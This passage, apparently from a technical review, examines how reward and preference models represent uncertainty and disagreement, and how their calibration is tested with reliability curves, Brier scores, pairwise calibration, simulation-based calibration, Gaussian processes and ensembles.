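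Lou and colleagues trained one version by maximum likelihood, which fits σ to the typical size of the errors. For another version, they drew a score from the normal distribution and minimised its squared distance from the rating R. Averaged over the random draws, this loss is

(μ − R)² + σ².

The training loss is smallest when σ is zero, however much the ratings vary. Any remaining spread therefore reflects where training stopped and is not an estimate of how much people disagree.

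They tested both versions on RewardBench, which contains 2,985 pairs of answers and measures how often a reward model gives the better answer the higher score. They also tested a version that outputs a single score, starting from two existing reward models.

| Version | Starting from Skywork-RM | Starting from Fsfairx-RM |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.5 | 84.4 |
| Single score | 92.0 | 88.3 |
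| Normal distribution, squared error | 92.9 | 89.9 |
| Normal distribution, maximum likelihood | 91.7 | 87.6 |

The version trained by maximum likelihood, the one that learns a meaningful spread, did slightly worse than the single score. The version trained on squared error did best, but its loss pushes the spread towards zero, so its advantage probably comes from the random noise during training. RewardBench does not test the spread, so these results neither support nor rule out a more flexible distribution.

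A one-dimensional conditional flow could replace the normal distribution. A language model would turn the prompt and answer into a vector h, and an increasing function T would turn normal noise z into a score s = T(z; h). Training on ratings would be simple because the flow gives the exact density of each observed score. But if the ratings are whole numbers, a flexible flow can increase its likelihood without limit by placing ever narrower spikes on those numbers. Adding a little random noise to the ratings prevents this.

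Lou and colleagues also mention QRM, a reward model by Dorka that learns quantiles of the score. A quantile function is an increasing map from a uniform random number to a score, the same kind of map that a one-dimensional flow with a uniform base computes. Quantiles can therefore describe skew and several peaks, although a short list of them does not give an exact density.

### What comparisons reveal about a score distribution

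Comparisons contain much less information about the shape of a score distribution, because they depend only on differences between scores. If an annotator's bad mood lowers every score by the same amount, her comparisons do not change, so no model can learn from them how much moods vary.

Preferences also depend on how the two scores are related across users. Suppose half of all users score answer A at 1 and the other half at 0, while half score answer B at 0.9 and the other half at −0.1, with no other noise. If the same people like both answers, everyone prefers A. If the people who like A dislike B, only half prefer A. A model that draws the two scores independently predicts 75% in both cases. Making each distribution more flexible does not correct this, because the model still ignores that one person gives both scores. It would need a shared variable for the user or context, as in Variational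 Preference Learning.

Choice noise hides much of the shape of an answer's score distribution, even when the other answer in the comparison has a fixed score. Suppose answer A scores 3 with half of the users and −3 with the other half. Against an answer that everyone scores at 1.5, A wins 41% of the time under Bradley–Terry noise. If A's scores instead followed a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, it would win 33% of the time. Telling these two distributions apart takes more than 100 comparisons of A with that one answer. A wider normal distribution could still match the 41%, so the learner would also need comparisons with several other answers whose scores it already knew. If each answer appears in only one or two comparisons, a flow can learn a two-peaked shape only by assuming that similar texts have similar score distributions.

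## Whether the learned uncertainty is calibrated

Where the choice data don't determine people's preferences, a model's estimates depend on its assumptions. Researchers therefore need to check its probabilities and intervals against data. Choice probabilities, disagreement between people and uncertainty about the learned preferences each need a different test, because a model can pass any one of these tests and still be useless.

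| What the model states | Test | Data needed | A useless model that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice probabilities | Reliability curve | One answer to each of many pairs | 50% for every pair |
| Disagreement between people | Pairwise calibration | Several people's answers to each pair | Opposing camps where everyone is really indifferent |
| A posterior over parameters | Interval coverage or simulation-based calibration | Simulated people with known parameters | A posterior that ignores the answers |

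### Reliability curves and the Brier score

To draw a reliability curve, a researcher sorts held-out pairs into bins by the predicted probability that people choose the first option, then plots how often they chose it in each bin against the bin's average prediction. A calibrated model's curve follows the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average absolute difference between the observed frequency and the average prediction, weighted by the number of pairs in each bin.

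Many preference datasets list the chosen answer first, which would make the observed frequency 100% in every bin. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring uncertainty in reward models, avoids this by including each pair in both orders.

The ECE does not penalise a model for being uninformative. Suppose people choose the first option 90% of the time in half of the pairs and 60% in the rest. A model that predicts 75% for every pair has an ECE of zero, and so does one that predicts 90% and 60% for the right pairs. The informative model has a better (lower) Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome (1 or 0). It scores 0.165, and the constant model scores 0.188. The Brier score also penalises overconfidence. A model that is always certain and right 92% of the time scores 0.080, while an equally accurate model with 92% confidence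 in every prediction scores 0.074.

Lee and colleagues report both measures for Variational Reward Factorization (VRF), their method for personalising reward models. VRF describes each user by a normal distribution, inferred from a few of her comparisons. It converts this distribution into weights on several reward functions that all users share. For a pair of answers, the program computes the reward difference under each shared function, then takes the weighted mean μ and variance σ² of these differences. The predicted choice probability is

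F(μ / √(1 + πσ²/8)),

where F is the logistic function. If two functions have equal weight and give differences of 4 and 0, then μ = 2 and σ² = 4. The prediction is 78%, compared with 88% if both functions gave a difference of 2.

This correction mixes two kinds of uncertainty. The weights may be spread out because the learner knows little about the user, or because the user combines both tastes. In VRF's reward formula, a user whose weights are known to be equal has a definite reward difference of 2, but the program still lowers her probability to 78%.

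| Data | Brier score, Bradley–Terry → VRF | ECE, Bradley–Terry → VRF | Log loss, Bradley–Terry → VRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most diverse users | 0.073 → 0.046 | 0.016 → 0.010 | 0.258 → 0.175 |
| PRISM | 0.240 → 0.224 | 0.084 → 0.027 | 0.686 → 0.635 |
| TL;DR, 100 comparisons per user | 0.260 → 0.239 | 0.135 → 0.076 | 0.757 → 0.686 |
| TL;DR, 150 comparisons per user | 0.250 → 0.245 | 0.116 → 0.122 | 0.728 → 0.720 |
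| Always predicting 50% | 0.250 | 0 | 0.693 |

(Log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual choice. The last row follows from the definitions.)

Calibration improves most clearly on PRISM, a collection of real people's conversations with an average of only 5.7 per user. On PersonalLLM, whose users are synthetic, ECE falls by less than VRF's standard deviation across random seeds. On TL;DR, which contains comparisons of summaries, VRF with 150 comparisons per user picks the right answer about 63% of the time but has a worse log loss than a constant prediction of 50%, so it must sometimes give the wrong answer a very high probability.

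Lee and colleagues compare VRF's calibration only with Bradley–Terry's. Dividing all of Bradley–Terry's reward differences by a constant chosen on held-out answers would also reduce overconfidence. The table therefore cannot show how much of the improvement comes from modelling individual users.

### The same split from two different populations

These measures pool all users, so errors about individuals can cancel out. Suppose that half of all users have a utility difference of +2 between answers A and B, and the other half have −2. Under Bradley–Terry, a user in the first group chooses A 88% of the time, and a user in the second 12%. The pooled choices split evenly, as they would if everyone were indifferent. A model that predicts 50% for every user therefore has an ECE of zero, but it is wrong by 38 percentage points about each of them.

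Asking the same user again shows the difference, as long as she does not repeat her first answer from memory. Her two answers agree with probability 0.88² + 0.12² = 0.79, compared with 0.50 if everyone is indifferent.

Repeated answers still leave much of the population's shape unknown. Write p for a user's probability of choosing A in this one question. Across users, the chance that the first m answers are all A is the average of pᵐ, which is the mth moment of the distribution of p. More generally, the chance of a particular sequence with k answers for A and n − k for B is the average of

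pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

Multiplying this out gives a sum of moments no higher than the nth. If each user answers the question n times, the data determine only the first n moments of the distribution, however many users take part.

Suppose utility differences follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3.37. Then p has the same first two moments in this population as in the two groups. Both distributions of p are symmetric around 50%, so their third moments are equal too.

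| Result for one question | Two groups at +2 and −2 | Normal population |
|---|---|---|
| One answer is A | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Two answers agree | 79.0% | 79.0% |
| Three answers agree | 68.5% | 68.5% |
| Four answers agree | 60.2% | 61.7% |
| Four answers split two and two | 6.6% | 11.2% |

The two populations' answers differ only from the fourth onwards, and even then it would take several hundred users to tell the populations apart reliably. Yet in the normal population, about 38% of users choose the same answer more than 95% of the time and about 10% are close to indifferent, while the two-group population contains neither kind of user.

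With three or fewer answers per user, a flow and a normal distribution could therefore fit the answers equally well while giving the population different shapes. The flow's shape would depend on its architecture, starting weights and any prior. Answers to different questions can add information, but only if the model links them correctly. For example, twenty choices between flats reveal a lot about how a person weighs rent against travel time if she weighs them the same way each time.

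### Matching the shares of people who disagree

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose a test for how well a model represents disagreement. Their model is an ensemble of reward functions with weights that add up to one. For each pair of answers, every function votes for the answer to which it gives the higher reward. The ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if

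E[(p̂ − p*)²] ≤ ε,

where p̂ is the weighted share of functions that vote for the first answer, p* is the share of people who prefer it, and the average runs over prompts and pairs of answers. If 70% of people prefer one answer, functions with about 70% of the weight should vote for it.

Many different populations of annotators can produce the same shares, so the data may not determine the true population. Halpern and colleagues therefore accept any ensemble that matches the shares and do not try to recover the true population.

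They prove that a small ensemble is enough, using the same reasoning as for an opinion poll. If k people are drawn at random and each one's reward function gets a weight of 1/k, the expected squared error for any pair is p*(1 − p*)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). At least one such ensemble must do no worse than the average, so 1/(4ε) functions, rounded up, are enough. With ε = 0.01, a typical error of ten percentage points, that means 25 functions however many people there are, and halving the typical error takes 100.

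The theorem does not show how to find the ensemble, because nobody can observe people's complete reward functions. Halpern and colleagues show that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, even with one prompt, a finite set of answers and the true shares for every pair. No known algorithm solves NP-hard problems efficiently in all cases.

Another theorem in the paper limits the total weight of outliers, meaning reward functions that disagree with people far more often than necessary. For any β of at least 2, reward functions whose disagreement rate is more than β times the lowest possible rate, plus a margin, have a total weight of at most 1/(β − 1). This bound is weak when people are divided. In MultiPref, one of the datasets used, the average majority is 63%, so even the best reward function disagrees with a random annotator at least 37% of the time. With β = 3, an outlier would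 have to disagree more than 111% of the time, which is impossible. For any β low enough to allow outliers, the bound is more than half of the weight.

### Measurements of pairwise calibration

Halpern and colleagues build the ensemble one reward model at a time. They train the first on the observed shares and each later one on the remaining errors, and they recompute all the weights after each addition. They trained eight models for each of four datasets, starting from Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

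| Dataset | Pairs | Average annotators per pair | Average majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4.0 | 63% |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 (reward models, not people) | 76% |
| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 3,217 | 7.56 | 84% |

On all four datasets, ensembles of two to four models had a lower squared error on held-out prompts than the best possible single reward function, which always votes for the majority's choice. The improvement levelled off at around six models.

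The benchmark is easy to beat when people are divided. If the majority's share is m, a single function that predicts the majority's choice has a squared error of (1 − m)², while a constant prediction of 50% has (m − 0.5)². The first error minus the second is 0.75 − m, so a constant 50% would beat the benchmark by about 0.12 on MultiPref and 0.01 on HelpSteer2, if the held-out pairs resemble the rest. Two equally weighted reward functions that rank every pair in opposite orders would predict 50% every time without containing any information about people's preferences. The results on PersonalLLM and Reddit TL;DR are more informative, because a constant 50% would not beat the benchmark there.

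Small groups of annotators also add an error that no ensemble can remove. If the population is evenly split and four people answer, the variance of the observed share is 0.0625, so even a perfect ensemble has a measured squared error of about 0.0625 on that pair. This added error is the same for every ensemble, so it does not change which one is best, but it makes the absolute error hard to interpret.

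Pairwise calibration cannot separate choice noise from disagreement because Halpern and colleagues assume that each annotator has a fixed preference. If everyone chose at random, a perfectly calibrated ensemble would contain two opposing groups of equal weight. Noise also distorts the size of real groups. If 70% of users have a utility difference of +2 and 30% have a difference of −2, about 65% of answers favour the first option, so the ensemble would have groups of 65% and 35% instead of 70% and 30%.

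A model can match the population's split on every pair of options and still be wrong about how many people like each option best. If half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly and nobody puts B first. Every pair also splits evenly if all six rankings are equally common, but then a third of people put B first. Halpern and colleagues note that pairwise data cannot distinguish such cases, and that richer questions, such as asking people to rank several answers, would be necessary.

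### Does a 90% interval contain the truth 90% of the time?

Simulation-based calibration tests a posterior on simulated people, whose true parameters are known:

1. The researcher draws a set of true parameters from the prior and simulates a person's answers.
2. The method under test produces a posterior from those answers, and the researcher draws, say, 99 samples from it.
3. The researcher records the rank of each true parameter among its samples.
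4. After many repetitions, every rank should be about equally common.

The true value falls near the lowest or highest rank too often if the posteriors are too narrow, and near the middle too often if they are too wide. This test would detect a flow that covered only the northern of two possible homes beside the railway, because in the half of the simulations where the mother lived to the south, her true position would be further south than almost every sample.

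A posterior that always equals the prior passes simulation-based calibration, because the true value and the samples come from the same distribution. The test would therefore miss posterior collapse. If the decoder ignores the latent variable, a user's answers contain no information about it, and the prior is the correct posterior. The test checks whether the learner has computed the model's posterior correctly, but not whether the model describes people.

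A learner can predict choice probabilities perfectly and still give incorrect intervals. In the model by Mikkola and colleagues, a learner that assumes twice the true noise rate s can have a perfect reliability curve, but its estimate of a normal belief density will have twice the true variance. Its central 90% interval then contains 98% of the expert's true belief. Simulations that use the same wrong noise rate would not reveal the error.

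Real comparisons can support valid confidence intervals for simpler quantities. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) studies leaderboards that rank language models by people's votes. It defines a model's score as an average over prompts, such as its average chance of beating another model. If the score is estimated by training a flexible network to predict the votes and averaging its predictions, the network's errors carry over into the average, and the usual confidence intervals do not account for them.

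Frauen and colleagues add a term that corrects for these errors. Suppose a network gives model A a 70% chance of winning on each of thousands of prompts, but people who judge a random 200 of them choose A only 60% of the time. The uncorrected average is 70%, and an interval based on the variation between predictions has zero width. The correction adds the average of the votes minus the predictions, here −10 percentage points, which gives 60% with a 95% interval of about seven points either way. The method can produce intervals for average scores even when the predictions come from a black-box model, but it does not provide a posterior for the utility of a single answer or the tastes of a single user.

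### Gaussian processes

A single fitted flow gives one utility function, while a Gaussian process gives a distribution over possible functions. Its prior treats the utilities of any set of options as jointly normal, and a formula called the kernel sets how strongly the utilities of similar options are correlated. Suppose each utility has variance 1, and those of two flats whose travel times differ by d minutes have correlation exp(−d²/200). Before any answers are collected, the difference in utility then has a standard deviation of about 0.2 for flats whose travel times differ by two minutes and about 1.3 for flats whose travel times differ by 20.

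Comparisons narrow this uncertainty for flats similar to those compared. If no flat in the data is more than 60 minutes from the centre, the data still provide almost no information about the choice between flats at 100 and 120 minutes. The prediction is close to 50%, and the 95% interval for the Bradley–Terry probability runs from about 7% to 93%. By contrast, if a flow's log-density is used as the utility, its predictions can become more and more confident further from the data, because the log-density keeps falling in the tails.

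The Gaussian process's intervals are right only if its kernel suits the utility function. If utility changes more abruptly than the kernel implies, the intervals are too narrow for options that lie between those compared. When Wang, Branke and Poloczek tested the Gaussian process with a linear utility, it was underconfident. It predicted 90% of choices correctly, but its scores imply an average confidence of at most 72%.

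The time needed for exact Gaussian process calculations also grows with the cube of the number of options. If one function represents all users, the posterior can become very narrow around an average that doesn't match any user's tastes. Predicting repeated answers correctly with a Gaussian process requires a separate function for each user or another way to represent differences in taste.

### Ensembles and other estimates of ignorance

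Ensembles estimate epistemic uncertainty more simply, by measuring how much separately trained models disagree. *RewardUQ* compares two kinds of ensemble with two other methods. One ensemble consists of several small networks trained on the same fixed embedding, and the other consists of several sets of small adjustments to the language model itself. The third method, dropout, repeats each prediction with random parts of the network switched off. The fourth is a Bayesian method that fits a linear reward to the embedding and gives a wider interval when the training comparisons contain little information about an answer's features.

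Each method gives an answer's reward as r ± βu, where u is the estimated uncertainty and β sets the interval's width. The upper bound on a choice probability combines the highest plausible reward for one answer with the lowest for the other. This can greatly overstate the uncertainty because comparisons do not determine the overall level of the rewards. Suppose one network gives two answers rewards of 5 and 4, and another gives them 1 and 0. Both predict a 73% chance that people choose the first answer. But with β = 1, the separate intervals allow any probability from 1% to 99.9%. *RewardUQ* reduces this problem for ensembles by penalising rewards that drift away from zero.

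The Bayesian method takes a shortcut in the opposite direction. To save computation, *RewardUQ* follows earlier work and gives every training comparison a weight of 1, whereas the usual formula weights each one by the slope of the logistic function, which is never more than 0.25. Where the data dominate the prior, this makes the estimated standard deviations at most half of what the usual formula would give, unless a larger β makes up for it.

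On RewardBench, no method consistently scored highest on a measure that rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident mistakes. The language model's size and earlier training mattered more than the choice of method. The Bayesian method did best in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of small networks after training on the UltraFeedback dataset. For two models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, the expected calibration error (ECE) was below 0.1 with every method.

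The error of the bounds was below 0.01, but this measure counts only observed frequencies that fall outside the bounds. Bounds of 0% and 100% for every pair would have no error. A small error therefore shows that the bounds are not too narrow on average, but they may still be far too wide. The comparison also averages over the pairs in a bin, so bounds that are wrong for individual pairs can look correct.

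Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) object in *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations* that nobody has explained well why disagreement within an ensemble should reflect uncertainty about human preferences. They instead base uncertainty on the number of comparisons. An option that has won its only two comparisons has a high winning rate but little evidence behind it. With a uniform prior, the 95% interval for its chance of winning runs from 29% to 99%. For an option that has won 140 of 200 comparisons, the interval is about 63% to 76%.

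Their method uses such counts in a prior for the rewards, then trains a network that gives each reward a mean and a standard deviation. In one simulated maze, an agent that avoided uncertain rewards spent an average of 5 time steps in the risky region, compared with 98 for the best alternative. That region had fewer comparisons, but it also had random disturbances to the agent's movement, so the result does not show how accurate the model's uncertainty estimates were. If the reward updates converge fully, the training loss is also smallest when the standard deviation is zero, which is the same problem as in Lou and colleagues' squared-error version.

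### What the flow experiments measured

The main experiments with flows in preference models used other measures.

| Work | What the flow represents | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Mikkola and colleagues | An expert's belief density | Wasserstein distance, marginal error |
| Rodrigues | The posterior of the average weights | Log-likelihood, run time |
| Kim and Kim | The posterior of one user's latent variable | Accuracy, active units |
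| Bockting and colleagues | A joint prior | Match to an expert's quantiles, agreement between runs |

None of these measures tests calibration directly. Log-likelihood comes closest, because it penalises overconfident choice probabilities, but it does not show whether a posterior has the right width. The distances used by Mikkola and colleagues detect a belief density that is too wide, as theirs often was because of the winner term. But these distances also respond to errors in location and shape, so they do not isolate the error in width.

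### A fair test of a flow

A fair test would change only the shape of the distribution. The flow, a normal distribution and a mixture of a few normal distributions would use the same comparisons, language model, decoder, link function and noise scale. They would also receive the same information about each user, whereas in Kim and Kim's experiments only the versions with a flow received the additional context vector. Each version would need the same amount of tuning and the same correction for overconfidence, such as dividing all reward differences by a constant chosen on held-out answers.

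The simulated users should include the two groups at +2 and −2 and the matching normal population. With three answers per user to a single question, no method can tell these populations apart, so a flow that produces two peaks for one and a single peak for the other must be using some other information. With ten answers each and thousands of users, a good method should recover the difference. The researcher could then check the posterior intervals against the known utilities and repeat the test with noise that violates the model's assumptions.

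With real people, the researcher would hold out some users entirely and ask others the same questions again after a delay. The researcher would then evaluate the choice probabilities with the Brier score, check the predictions about lasting tastes against how often the repeated answers agree, and check the predicted shares on pairs with many annotators. Comparing epistemic uncertainty would also require fitting each version of the model several times to resampled data.
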